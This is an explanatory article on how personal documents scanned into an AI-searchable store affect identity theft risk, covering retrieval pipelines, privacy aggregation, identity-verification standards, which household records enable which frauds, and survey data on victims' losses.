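# Identity theft risk from personal documents that an AI system can search

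## Identity theft, personal document stores and AI search

Identity theft is the use of another person's identifying information without permission, usually to get money, credit, services or benefits. The information is mostly ordinary, such as a name, date of birth, account number or passport number. Most adults have given these details to dozens of organisations and also keep their own copies, on paper and increasingly as scans. Some people now connect those scans to a language model, the type of AI program behind chatbots, so that they can ask for a fact instead of searching for the page. A thief who gets access to the collection may be able to find information just as quickly. How much this adds to the risk of fraud depends partly on what thieves could already do and partly on how the collection works.

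### The forms of identity theft

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which takes reports of identity theft from the public, lists uses of stolen details that range from shopping with the victim's credit card to giving the victim's name when arrested.

In account takeover, the thief gains control of an account that the victim already has, such as a bank account or a mailbox. Someone who copies a card number and buys something with it has misused the account without controlling it. Harrell and Thompson (2023), in *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021*, a survey report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, count both account takeover and this kind of misuse as "misuse of an existing account". This category also covers email, social media, mortgage and insurance accounts, and is by far the most common kind of identity theft in their data.

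New-account fraud means opening credit, a bank account or a service in the victim's name. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls the credit-card version third-party application fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen or fake documents to open a card account in someone else's name. Passport scans and bank statements are most directly useful for new-account fraud, because an institution that has never met the applicant has to rely on an identity check to decide whether applicants are who they say they are.

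In tax and benefit fraud, the thief files a tax return as the victim and collects the refund, or claims unemployment or welfare payments in the victim's name. In medical identity theft, the thief gets treatment on the victim's insurance. These crimes take no money from the victim's bank account, so checking bank statements does not help much. The FTC warns that credit monitoring services will not detect a stolen tax refund either.

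Synthetic identity fraud differs from the other types because the person named as the loan applicant does not exist. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* gives the definition that twelve fraud experts, whom the Fed brought together in 2020, agreed on. They defined it as combining pieces of personal information to fabricate a person or entity, in order to commit a dishonest act for gain. The group separated primary elements, which together usually identify one individual (name, date of birth, Social Security number), from supplemental ones such as an address or phone number, which make an identity more believable but cannot establish it alone. A typical synthetic identity combines a child's real Social Security number with an invented name and a working email address. The child is a victim of ordinary identity theft but may not find out for years, because the bills go to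 the invented person. If every element is invented, the fraud involves no identity theft. Some people use a synthetic identity to get a job or a flat that they could not get under their own details, rather than to steal money.

Identity theft differs from a scam in which the victim pays willingly. UK Finance calls fraud unauthorised when a third party moves the money, and authorised when a criminal deceives the account holder into sending it. A house buyer who means to pay a deposit to a solicitor, but sends it to a criminal who has supplied new account details, is a victim of authorised fraud. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, criminals persuade bank customers to give them a one-time passcode, then use it to load the customer's card into a digital wallet. The customer took part, but the criminal did the spending, and UK Finance counts it as card fraud.

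A thief may pose as the victim to an institution or as an institution to the victim. Private records help with both. For example, a caller who can quote last month's mortgage payment is easier to mistake for the bank.

### From a paper passport to an AI answer

Suppose a household of two adults and a child has 600 scanned documents, about 1,500 pages in all: passports, driving licences, birth certificates, seven years of tax returns, bank statements, payslips and insurance cards. Together these files form a document store, a collection of personal records in one place. One of the adults wants to type "what is my passport number?" and get the number back. This requires several pieces of software, most of which leave behind a copy of the number.

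The adult begins by photographing the passport's photo page with a phone. The photo is an image with no searchable text, so a search for "passport" won't find it unless the file name includes that word. The passport number is now both on paper and in the photo. Phones commonly back up photos to a cloud account, so there is probably another copy on a company's servers. If the adult emailed the photo to a laptop, there are also copies in the sent folder and the inbox.

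Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the picture into text. The software finds the parts of the image that contain writing, splits them into lines and works out the most probable characters in each line. Passports are easy to read this way because the number is printed on the page and repeated in the two machine-readable lines at the foot, along with the holder's name, nationality, date of birth, sex and the expiry date. Those lines also include check digits, which let software catch most misreadings. Many scanning programs store the recognised text in the PDF as an invisible layer behind the picture, while others keep it in a separate database. Either way, a computer can then find and copy the number. At 2,000 characters a page, the text of the household's 1,500 pages comes to three million characters, or around three megabytes, which is about the size of one phone photograph.

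Next, the software builds an index so that it doesn't have to go through every page for every question. A keyword index lists the places where each word occurs, like the index at the back of a book. Strings of digits count as words, so the passport number usually gets an entry. The index matches only what is written, so a search for "salary" will miss a payslip that has "gross pay" on it.

Indexing by meaning gets around this. The software cuts the text into passages, often a few hundred words long, and a model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, usually several hundred to a few thousand numbers long. Training has adjusted that model so that passages about similar things get similar lists. To compare two lists *a* and *b*, the software commonly calculates

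similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where the top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. The value is 1 for lists that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose, with three numbers in place of a thousand, that the question about the passport becomes (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), the passport page (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) and a payslip (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The question scores 0.99 against the passport page and 0.26 against the payslip. The database normally keeps each passage's text beside its embedding, which makes one more readable copy of the passport number.

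When the adult types the question, the software converts it into an embedding, ranks the passages by similarity, often combines this with a keyword search, and passes the top few to the language model. In this household, the top ten might well include the passports of all three people, an expired passport, and a visa form and a travel insurance policy that repeat the number. The child's date of birth would then reach the model even though the question was about one adult's passport number.

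Retrieval is needed because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. According to Android Authority, Google's Gemini assistant cannot process a whole inbox or photo library at once, so Google uses a step it calls "context packing" to bring up the relevant details.

The surrounding program then combines the passages, the question and some standing instructions into a single prompt, and the model generates an answer. The model can misidentify whose passport "my" refers to or which passport is current. The answer, including the passport number, goes into the conversation history, which many products copy to every device where the user is signed in. If the model runs on a company's servers, the prompt passes through them, and the company may keep a copy for as long as its retention policy allows. A household that runs everything on its own computer avoids that copy but still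 has all the earlier ones. Some assistants can also skip text recognition and work directly from the image. Gemini, for example, can retrieve a car's number plate from a photo, according to Fortune (2026).

Finally, the developer may give the model tools, which are operations it can request, such as searching the mailbox, sending a message, filling in a web form or uploading a file. The model produces a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt. If the adult asks the assistant to check in for a flight, the number goes to the airline, whose database holds a copy that the household cannot delete. Deleting the original scan at home may not remove the number either, because the text layer, index entries, stored passage and old conversation may all remain, depending on the product.

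### Aggregation and practical obscurity

Every fact those stages gather about the household was already on paper somewhere. Gathering them might still matter because of what privacy law calls aggregation, which is bringing together separate pieces of information that reveal or allow more than each does alone. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2006) lists it among the distinct problems that arise once somebody holds information about people. A date of birth is of little use by itself, but with a passport number, an address history and an employer's name, it may satisfy an identity check.

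Legal scholars still disagree about whether the law can approach privacy through a list of problems or must first define its essence. Solove (2026) defends the list as more inclusive and flexible. The list is enough for judging a document store, but its account of aggregation needs adjusting. Aggregation in Solove's sense is mostly something that companies and governments do to people, whereas here the household aggregates its own documents for convenience and is harmed only if somebody else gets in.

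Practical obscurity is the protection records have when they are hard to find or combine, even though no rule forbids doing so. The idea comes from a dispute over FBI "rap sheets", criminal histories that the bureau compiles from local, state and federal sources and keeps on millions of people, according to FIRE's case summary, *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee*. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press sued in 1979 to obtain the records of members of the Medico family under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the Reporters Committee, the FBI released the files of the brothers who died during the litigation but withheld that of Charles, the last one living.

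Much of the information in the file was already public in court registers and police blotters, but the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FBI in March 1989 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly*, 1989). The justices saw a great difference between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations around the country and a computerised summary in one place. The decision concerned what the government must release, so it gives households no rights over their own folders, but its reasoning applies fairly well to a folder of 600 scans.

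US federal court files became less obscure once they went online, because people no longer had to travel to a courthouse to see them. In 2002 Congress ordered privacy rules to go with the change. Since December 2007, filers have had to black out the day and month of anyone's birth and all but the last four digits of Social Security and financial account numbers (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2022). To check how well this worked, researchers at the Federal Judicial Center searched 3.9 million documents from a single month in late 2013 and found at least one full Social Security number in 5,437 of them, under 0.14 percent. Their 2010 study had found a lower share because they had not run text recognition (OCR) on scanned pages, so their search missed numbers that anybody could see by opening the file.

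Even the last four digits of a Social Security number are a problem when combined with other information. In 2015 the federal rules committees received a proposal to redact the whole number, on the argument that for many people the other digits can be worked out from other sources. The committees rejected it, mainly because bankruptcy courts need the last four digits and the committees wanted one rule for all courts. They have since given up on uniformity. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would require complete redaction in civil and criminal cases and leave the bankruptcy rule unchanged. The change could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest.

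### Four ways of keeping the same records

The household could keep its 600 documents in any of four set-ups.

*Scattered records* are scans left wherever they happened to land, such as two mailboxes, two phones, an old laptop and a downloads folder, with no common index. They are easier to find than they used to be, because mail programs search attachments and many phones now recognise text in photographs, but a thief who gets into one of these places gets only part of the collection.

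A *searchable folder* keeps all of a person's documents in one place, on a home computer or a cloud drive, with their text recognized and indexed by keyword. The person types a word, gets a list of files and opens them. No language model is involved.

A *read-only assistant* adds the index by meaning and a language model that answers questions from the folder. It cannot do anything else, such as send a message or change a file. The only text it receives from outside the folder is the household's questions.

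An *acting assistant* has tools, reads incoming mail and messages, and can send or upload information. Text written by strangers therefore enters the same prompt as the household's records, and the same program can send information outside the household.

Real products do not always fit neatly into the read-only or acting category. In January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, a feature that connects Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). It is off by default, and the user chooses which apps to link. Linking Gmail exposes the assistant to text from strangers, which is one of the two things that distinguish an acting assistant from a read-only one. This exposure exists even if the assistant cannot send anything, though someone who only asks it questions might think of it as read-only.

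In all four set-ups, the bank, the employer, the tax office and the insurer keep their own copies, whatever the household does with its folder. The household can influence the added risk, which is the risk with the AI system minus the risk without it. That difference depends on what the household would otherwise have done. If it already had a searchable folder, the assistant adds a model, more copies and perhaps some tools. If the family gathered and scanned paper documents for the assistant to use, the added risk includes the risk from those steps too.

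## Taking stock: which records, alone or together, let someone be impersonated

The number of documents in the household, 600, is a poor measure of its risk. Seven years of monthly statements for the two adults' two bank accounts and monthly payslips for their two jobs would account for 336 of the files, but the hundredth payslip gives a thief almost nothing that the first did not. A useful inventory therefore lists what each kind of record would allow someone to do, which depends on how institutions verify identity.

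### Claiming an identity and proving it

A name, date of birth, address or tax number lets an institution work out which customer or citizen an applicant claims to be. A password, a phone that receives codes or a live face helps to prove the claim, because a stranger should not have it. Documents such as passports and driving licences link identifying details to a person, because the issuer checked who the holder was and the photo ties the printed details to a particular face. A utility bill is weaker evidence because it only ties a name to an address.

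Institutions have often treated identifying details as proof of identity. The UK government's *How to prove and verify someone's identity*, last updated in November 2024, tells organisations not to use National Insurance numbers, which the UK uses for tax and benefits, in this way. People have good reasons to give the number to employers, pension providers and landlords, and cannot control what happens to it afterwards. Some receive one automatically just before they turn 16, without proving who they are. The number can help an organisation find the right record, but it is not evidence that the applicant is the person in that record.

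*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) goes further and proposes phasing out lifelong numbers such as the US Social Security number. It calls them "universal join keys" because anyone who holds a tax file, a medical file and a bank file with the same number can match the three, even decades later. Under the proposed replacement, a person would give each service a different number that nobody else could link to the others. The British approach is much cheaper and would remove most of the number's value for opening accounts, though not its value for matching records. Matching matters less inside the household's store, where the files are already together under the family's names, than when a thief combines the store with data stolen elsewhere.

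### What identity checks require

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current US standard for identity checks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released it in July 2025 as part of the first major revision of its identity guidelines since 2017. Federal agencies must follow it, and other organisations may choose to.

The standard divides a check into three steps. In *resolution*, the institution collects enough details to single out one person. In *validation*, it confirms that the evidence is genuine and that the details match a reliable source, such as the driving licence agency's records. In *verification*, it confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant.

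A scan of an adult's driving licence usually gives a thief the government number that the standard requires among the core details and the five others it recommends: first name, middle name, last name, date of birth and address. The thief can therefore get through resolution. Comparing the details with official records doesn't stop the thief either, because the details are real, though it works better against an invented person. The institution has to catch the thief by inspecting the document or at verification, when the applicant may have to return a code sent to an address on record, log in to an existing account or match the photo on the licence.

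Temoshok and colleagues grade identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. A bank account or student card is fair, a physical driving licence is strong, and a passport is superior because software can verify the digital signature on its chip. The lowest level of assurance requires one piece of evidence. Each of the two higher levels requires one superior piece, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair. At the highest level, the applicant must also attend in person, deal with a trained agent and give a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint.

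The British guidance scores evidence from 1 to 4. A letter from a local authority scores 1, a birth certificate 2, a photocard driving licence 3 and a biometric passport 4. It also sets four levels of confidence, based on which impostors a check should stop. Low confidence reduces the risk from invented identities and from strangers with no connection to the victim. Medium confidence adds some protection against impostors with private information, such as someone in the victim's HR department. High confidence also gives some protection against impostors who are close friends or family, and against those who do not match the victim's photo or biometric data. A thief with a household's stored documents is like the HR employee but has far more information, and low confidence offers no particular protection against such a person.

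A newer edition, *How to check someone's identity (1.0)* (2026), applies to digital identity services certified under the latest version of the UK's rules, which came into force on 2 September 2026. The older edition will remain in use for some time because services that already hold a certificate have at least 15 months to move to the new rules, according to *Commencing transition from 0.4 to 1.0* (2026), an announcement from the UK's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA).

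### Why copies and known facts are weak proof

A passport earns the top score because of its chip, its hologram and inks that look different under ultraviolet light. A scan keeps the number and the photo but loses these features, so staff who check a document's security features in person under the British guidance must refuse scans, photos and photocopies. In a remote check of those features, the applicant must take the picture during the check rather than upload an old one. NHS Employers' *Identity checks standard* (2025), which covers hiring in England's health service, lets a remote applicant send a scan first, but the applicant must then hold up the original on a video call. Similarly, under the US standard, if a service cannot verify a passport's digital signature, the passport counts as strong evidence at best, and the applicant needs a second document for the middle level.

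Scans still have some value to a thief. The lowest British score for genuineness allows a scan if it looks right and has no obvious errors. Many landlords and small firms follow neither standard and accept copies by email. Thieves can also use scans to forge documents and faces, which AI has made easier.

Knowing a fact is weak proof of identity because it shows only that the applicant has seen the information. Temoshok and colleagues forbid institutions to verify identity with questions about personal history, though institutions may still use them as an extra fraud check. The British guidance allows such questions under certain conditions, including that someone who has stolen the victim's wallet or phone should not be able to answer all of them. Under that guidance, the best questions draw on information that nobody outside the immediate family could get without breaking the law. A thief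 who has already broken the law to get the household's statements and tax returns could probably answer many of them.

The argument for keeping the questions is that people without a passport or smartphone need another way to prove their identity. The US standard instead lets institutions use specially trained staff for difficult cases and accept someone vouching for the applicant. This seems better where the threat is a stolen archive, although it costs more.

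Questions whose answers keep changing are harder for a thief to answer. In one British example, the institution makes a zero-value transaction to the applicant's bank account with a short-lived code attached, and the applicant must log in to read it. A folder of last year's statements would not contain the code, but a household's assistant with access to current transactions might be able to read it. An acting assistant that reads the mailbox can also see codes sent by email. In an inventory, a live mailbox therefore belongs with passwords and devices, because it can be used to prove identity.

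### The household's inventory

The household can list its records by type and person rather than file by file. For each type, it can note the details included, whether anyone can change them after a theft, and how a thief could misuse them. Expired documents belong on the list because some may still be accepted as evidence of identity. Under the British guidance, an expired UK passport may be accepted but an expired UK driving licence may not, and the US standard lets each service set its own policy on expired documents.

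File names can mislead, so some of the files are worth opening. A scanned notebook may contain passwords, and a PDF from an accountant may include a copy of a passport.

| Record | Details it carries | Can they be changed? | Misuse it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Name, date of birth, photo, passport number | A new passport brings a new number; the date of birth is permanent | New-account fraud |
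| Driving licence | Name, date of birth, address, photo, licence number | The licence number, in some places | New-account fraud |
| Birth certificate | Name, date and place of birth, usually parents' names | Almost never | Support for a false claim, especially in a child's name |
| Tax return | Tax numbers, address, income, often a bank account | The bank account easily; tax numbers only in rare cases | Tax fraud, new-account fraud |
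| Bank statement | Account number, address, employer, salary, payments | The account number; past payments are permanent | Posing as the bank, account takeover |
| Payslip | Employer, pay, often a tax number | The employer, by changing jobs | New-account fraud, posing as the employer |
| Insurance card or medical letter | Member number, insurer, doctor, treatment | The member number, usually; medical history is permanent | Medical identity theft, posing as a clinic |
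| Saved passwords or recovery codes | Direct access to an account | Yes, in minutes | Account takeover |

Passwords are the most dangerous records on the day of a theft and among the least dangerous a week later, if the household notices and changes them. A birth certificate gives a thief little immediate access, but its details will still be correct in thirty years.

How private a record feels is an unreliable guide to its place in the inventory. An old letter about a skin condition may be more embarrassing than a driving licence, but it is much less useful for opening an account. European data protection law gives special protection to categories such as health and religion. JD Supra, a legal news service, notes that in breach examples published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a breach can require a warning to the people affected even if it involves none of those categories.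 Every example in which the board would require a warning mentions a risk of identity theft.

### Counting what the records allow together

Four common checks show how much the combination of records matters. Two are the lowest and middle US levels of identity checking. In the third, Haringey Council in London asks people claiming benefits for an identity document and an official letter showing their National Insurance number. The fourth is the British criminal-record check for certain jobs, which requires one document from a main group and two more from a wider list, according to a 2022 copy of its rules from the Diocese of Ely.

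The counts below are for one adult, as if the household could face checks in both countries. They include scans of the right kinds of document, even if the institution would not accept a scan.

| Check | Documents needed | Passport or licence scan alone | Tax return alone | Whole store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, lowest level | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| US, middle level | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Council benefit claim | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, or 2 with a tax-office letter |
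| Criminal-record check | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 or more |

A single scan covers only the lowest US level. The whole store covers three of the four checks, or all four if someone filed a letter from the tax office with the returns. An institution that followed its own rules would still require an original document, a live face or a code, so these numbers show what a thief could present to a careless one.

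Storing ten times as many payslips would not change any number in the table. Deleting this adult's passport and driving licence scans, two files that make up a third of one percent of the store, would cut both US counts to zero and leave the benefit claim without an identity document.

The tax return scores zero throughout because none of these checks accepts it as an identity document, but it isn't harmless. A federal return normally has five of the six core details in the US standard, all but the date of birth, and a US passport has all but the address. Together they supply all six, and the other 598 files add nothing to that list. The driving licence has all six by itself, but it doesn't show income, a Social Security number or a bank account, all of which the return usually shows.

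A tax return is nearly enough on its own for some frauds. Someone who files a false return in the victim's name needs the right details but may never have to show an identity document. A joint return also exposes the Social Security numbers of both adults and the child.

The number of files occasionally matters. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which runs criminal-record checks, asks applicants for all previous names and five years of addresses. One tax return gives only one address, but seven consecutive returns probably give the whole five-year history. Extra returns help a thief because each can add a new fact, which a hundredth payslip rarely does.

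Accountants often send clients one PDF containing the tax return, wage forms and bank details, sometimes with a copy of the client's identity document. That file can hold most of what the rest of the store does, so the household should assess it as if it were a separate store rather than one document out of 600.

### Records about other people

The child's few documents deserve their own entry because a child has no credit history to contradict a false application and no reason to check for one. Under the US standard, services that check under-18s must let an adult vouch for them, because children may lack the usual evidence. A child's identity therefore depends heavily on a birth certificate, an identity number and a parent's word. The household's store contains the first two, which will stay the same when the child turns 18.

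Adults who look after elderly parents often keep their parents' pension letters, medical records and powers of attorney. A power of attorney is unusual because it helps a person act for someone else without pretending to be them. Temoshok and colleagues give a notarised power of attorney as an example of evidence that someone vouching for an applicant has a relationship with them. A stolen copy could therefore help a thief pose as the parent's representative.

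Relatives can be a risk too. They know the answers to many personal questions, which is why the British guidance treats only confidence levels of high and above as protecting against them. They may also have access to the folder, so the inventory should record who can open each set of records, including an adult child who helped set up the account years ago.

If one of the adults were a bookkeeper with tax returns for 40 clients, the store would put 40 more people at risk, none of whom chose the software. European data protection law exempts purely household activity, but it requires a bookkeeping business to document data breaches and report some of them to the regulator within 72 hours. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches* summarises these rules.

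### Records that help a thief deceive the victim

Some records that are useless for passing an identity check can still be very useful for tricking the person they describe. A bank statement can show where someone shops, who employs them and how much they earn. Cybersecurity specialist Rachel Tobac warned that scammers could use leaked purchase records to write messages that mention real merchants, dates and amounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Using AI for Financial Advice?*. Medical letters can be used in a similar way, because a call about "your appointment with Dr Patel on Thursday" sounds genuine to someone who has that appointment.

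This kind of deception can supply whatever the store lacks. A thief with a passport scan does not have the victim's face or phone, but the victim may use them if the request seems to come from the bank. Temoshok and colleagues list this among the threats to identity checks, and give the example of an attacker who poses as a possible employer and persuades someone to submit their own identity evidence. As institutions rely less on copies of documents and knowledge of personal facts, thieves have more reason to approach the victim directly. Records that make such an approach convincing may then be more useful to a thief than another identity document.

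Records of recent activity, such as card payments and appointments, also go out of date quickly. A scammer could use last week's card payment to make a false fraud alert convincing, but one from 2020 is almost useless. A birth certificate from 2020 is as useful as ever. The inventory should therefore include the date of the newest record of each kind and whether new ones arrive automatically. A folder that the household updates once a year, after the tax return, contains little that would help a scammer make a convincing call this week, but an assistant connected to the mailbox can find this morning's appointment reminder.

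## What identity theft costs its victims

Most victims of identity theft lose no money of their own, and about half clear up the problem within a day. A minority lose hundreds or thousands of dollars and are still dealing with the theft months later. Their experience is more relevant to the household with 600 documents, because passports and tax returns are mainly useful to thieves for the kinds of theft that cause this damage. National figures combine both groups, and some headline totals also include scams.

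### How many victims there are

The best estimate for the United States comes from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which surveys a sample of the whole population, including people who never reported a theft. Harrell and Thompson estimate that 23.9 million people, 9.1 percent of residents aged 16 or over, were victims in the year before their interviews in the second half of 2021. About 22 percent had been victims at some point in their lives. About 93,300 people completed the survey, and the overall response rate was about 46 percent, although the bureau found little sign that this distorted the results. The survey leaves out children under 16, failed attempts and thefts that victims had not yet discovered.

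The FTC's database received 1,135,291 identity theft reports in 2024, according to the agency's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). The reports are voluntary and unverified.

*U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*, from the credit bureau Experian, gives the FTC's count of identity theft reports for 2025 as 1,358,253. It describes this as a 31 percent rise in one paragraph and a 19.6 percent rise in another. The 19.6 percent figure is the one-year rise from the FTC's 2024 count. The 31 percent figure covers two years, because Experian calculated it from 1,036,845, which differs from the FTC's 2023 count by ten reports, probably because the FTC revises old totals as late reports arrive. From 2024 to 2025, total reports rose by about 223,000 and credit card reports by about 149,000. Reports of employment and tax fraud, for which a stolen tax return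 would be most useful, fell by about 6 percent.

More reports do not necessarily mean more victims. In the 2021 survey, only 1.3 percent of victims had contacted the FTC about their latest theft, which would be about 311,000 people. The FTC's database recorded 1,434,477 identity theft reports that year. The database also collects reports from other agencies, which explains part of the gap, but some of the reports were probably false. CDIA, the trade association for US credit bureaus, cites a September 2021 report by the FTC's inspector general, which found patterns in that year's complaints suggesting possible fraudulent use of the reporting website. Credit bureaus have to remove debts that result from identity theft, so a borrower can try to erase a real debt by blaming a thief. The bureaus have an interest in stressing this, but prosecutors have found cases too. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel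 Network News* (2026) describes two in Texas that involved false identity theft reports.

Javelin Strategy & Research, a consultancy that surveys US adults every year, found 18 million victims of identity fraud in 2025, according to Nawrocki (2026), in *Identity Fraud and the Erosion of Trust in the Age of AI*. Javelin's *Fraud Losses Stabilize, But AI-Driven Threats Are Eroding Trust* (2026) describes the study as independent but supported by TransUnion, Fiserv, Plaid and Mastercard, which all do business in payments, credit or fraud prevention. The small sample may be a bigger weakness than the sponsors. The previous edition also found 18 million victims, from a survey of 5,023 adults, according to AARP's *Identity Fraud and Scams Cost Americans $47 Billion in 2024*. That is about 7 percent of US adults, so the estimate would rest on roughly 340 victims, compared with about 8,500 in the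 government survey. A few unusually large losses among 340 people could noticeably change the estimate of total national losses.

In the UK, member organisations of the fraud prevention service Cifas file the cases they detect in a shared database. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports a record total of more than 444,000 cases for 2025. Over 242,000 of these were identity fraud, 3 percent fewer than in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025*. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports a 9 percent rise in identity fraud cases in the first half of 2026, to nearly 130,000. These figures count cases, not people, and exclude fraud that the members do not detect.

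### Existing accounts and new ones

In the government survey, the latest theft involved an existing account for 85 percent of victims, and only 3 percent of victims had suffered only new-account fraud. But the FTC's 2024 reports of credit card fraud mostly involved new accounts, with 406,110 reports compared with 52,428 for misused existing accounts. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit that gives victims free advice, found in its *2026 Trends in Identity Report* (2026) that half of its misuse cases from April 2025 to March 2026 were account takeovers and 38 percent were new accounts.

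The survey and the FTC's reports differ because victims have more reason to report some types of identity theft than others. Someone who spots a strange card payment can get a new card from the bank and has no reason to tell the government, but someone who finds an unknown loan on their credit file needs an official report to dispute it, which the FTC's website provides. The survey is therefore a better measure of how common each type is, while the FTC's reports better show which types cause enough trouble for victims to seek help.

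The 9.1 percent figure is too high a starting point for estimating a household's risk from its documents, because it includes card misuse, which a thief can commit with just the card number. The survey found that in the past year 0.3 percent of people had suffered only new-account fraud, 0.6 percent had suffered only some other misuse of personal information, such as a false tax return, and 0.5 percent had suffered one of these along with another type of identity theft. These groups total about 1.4 percent, or 3.6 million people. That total omits cases in which thieves used documents to take over a bank account, but it is closer to the risk that a folder of passports and tax returns could affect.

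### Scam losses in the headline totals

The $15.8 billion in Experian's headline is the total of losses that people attributed to fraud, mostly scams. The FTC counts identity theft separately and gives no dollar total for it. Investment scams account for about half of the 2025 fraud total, according to the FTC's 2026 testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy*. In FBI data reported by Fox News, identity theft accounted for $48.5 million of the $7.7 billion in 2025 losses among Americans aged 60 and over, well under 1 percent.

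Those totals also leave out a lot of money, because few victims complain. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8 percent of mass-market fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. In April 2025 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made recommendations that included a government-wide estimate of scams, but the FBI disagreed.

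Javelin measures both and finds the opposite balance, with $27.3 billion in identity fraud losses and $10.7 billion in scam losses for 2025, according to Digital Transactions' *The Decrease in Identity Fraud and Scam Losses Might Be an Omen* (2026). Surveys capture many small card frauds that nobody would report to the FTC, which probably explains much of the difference. Javelin's combined total of $38 billion includes scams, so quoting it as the cost of identity theft overstates that cost by about 40 percent.

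### Money, time and distress

The table gives the survey's figures for the main types of theft, based on each victim's most recent incident. "Own loss" is money that nobody had paid back by the time of the interview, plus costs such as legal fees. The median covers only victims who had such a loss, while the average covers all victims. For new accounts, for example, 9.2 percent of victims had an own loss. Their mean loss was $1,900, which comes to $175 when spread across all victims.

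| Most recent theft | Share of victims | Had an own loss | Median own loss | Average over all victims | Severe distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing credit card | 30.5% | 9.4% | $70 | $43 | 5.4% |
| Existing bank account | 23.7% | 18.5% | $100 | $141 | 10.7% |
| Email or social media account | 16.1% | 4.9% | $200 | $66 | 7.9% |
| Several existing accounts | 8.9% | 20.1% | $200 | $169 | 16.4% |
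| New account only | 3.2% | 9.2% | $800 | $175 | 17.5% |
| Other misuse of personal information | 6.9% | 8.6% | $200 | $132 | 13.1% |
| All victims | 100% | 12.5% | $100 | $99 | 9.8% |

Thieves obtained something of value from 57 percent of victims. Among those victims, the median amount was $200 and the mean was $880. Victims bore only about a fifth of the total because banks and other companies refunded most of it. New-account victims were no more likely than credit card victims to lose their own money, but when they did, their typical loss was more than ten times as large. The averages may understate the worst cases because the Census Bureau masks the largest amounts to protect privacy.

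Harrell and Thompson found that 86 percent of victims had resolved their financial or credit problems by the time of the interview. They spent a median of one hour and a mean of four hours doing so. The other 14 percent had spent a mean of nine hours so far, and the new-account victims among them had spent a mean of 12.5. Hours are a poor measure of strain, since a victim may wait weeks for an answer to one phone call. About 4 percent of people who resolved their problems within a day were severely distressed, compared with 20 percent of those who took one to three months. Long cases may cause distress, or the worst thefts may take longest to resolve.

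Surveys of victims who asked for help show far worse outcomes. According to Experian's summary of the Identity Theft Resource Center's 2025 survey, 48 percent of the victims the center had advised were still dealing with the problem, compared with 6 percent of victims who had never contacted it. More than 35 percent of the advised victims reported losing over $10,000, and 11 percent reported losing over $1 million, according to the center.

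Those two loss figures call for a lot of caution. The Identity Theft Resource Center emailed a sample of the 4,122 people it had responded to and received answers from 4 percent of that sample, according to its *2025 Consumer Impact Report* (2025). That is at most 165 people, so the 11 percent who lost over $1 million would be 18 people or fewer. The organisation also helps scam victims, and losses of that size are much more typical of investment scams than of a stolen tax return.

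Its figures on self-harm vary so much between samples that none is reliable on its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Scam Victims Have Considered Self-Harm* reports that 68 percent of self-identified victims had seriously considered self-harm, compared with 14 percent of those who had contacted the organisation. The magazine interprets this as a sign that professional help works, but differences in how the survey found the two groups could also explain it. In the later 2026 report, the share was just under 10 percent among the 261 people who answered the questions on emotional impact. Even this lowest figure is serious, and it comes from people whose cases were bad enough that they sought help.

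In the 2026 report, 25.6 percent of the 6,188 people who contacted the Identity Theft Resource Center were dealing with two or more incidents, up from 23.5 percent the year before. Account takeover affected 18 percent of people with one incident and 80 percent of those with four or more. A thief who controls a mailbox or phone account can reset other passwords and intercept lenders' warnings about new applications, so several incidents may stem from a single theft.

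These figures mostly leave out children because the government survey covers only people 16 and older. Of the misuse cases involving children and other dependents in the 2026 report, 40 percent were fraudulent employment, in which someone uses the victim's Social Security number to get a job. That sample included only 204 victims.

### Who bears the loss

US law protects credit card holders best. The Truth in Lending Act limits their liability for unauthorised use to $50, and many card issuers waive even that. Bank accounts and debit cards come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, where protection depends on how quickly the victim reports the problem. Someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50, but reporting later can raise that to $500. A victim who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank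 sending the statement that shows it may have to bear all later losses that a prompt report would have prevented. If the thief used only the account details, without a card or similar device, only the 60-day deadline applies. These differences in protection may help explain why bank account victims were twice as likely as credit card victims to lose their own money.

In new-account fraud, the lender normally bears the loss because the victim never agreed to the loan, but the victim has to convince the lender of this. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau must block fraudulent entries within four business days of receiving an identity theft report, proof of identity and a list of the entries. Until then, the victim may find it hard to borrow or rent. Among 147 people who answered the Identity Theft Resource Center's questions on financial impact, 29 percent said a lender had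 denied them credit and 15 percent said a bank had refused them a current account. If a thief steals a tax refund, the tax office still owes the real taxpayer the money, but the theft can delay payment for a long time.

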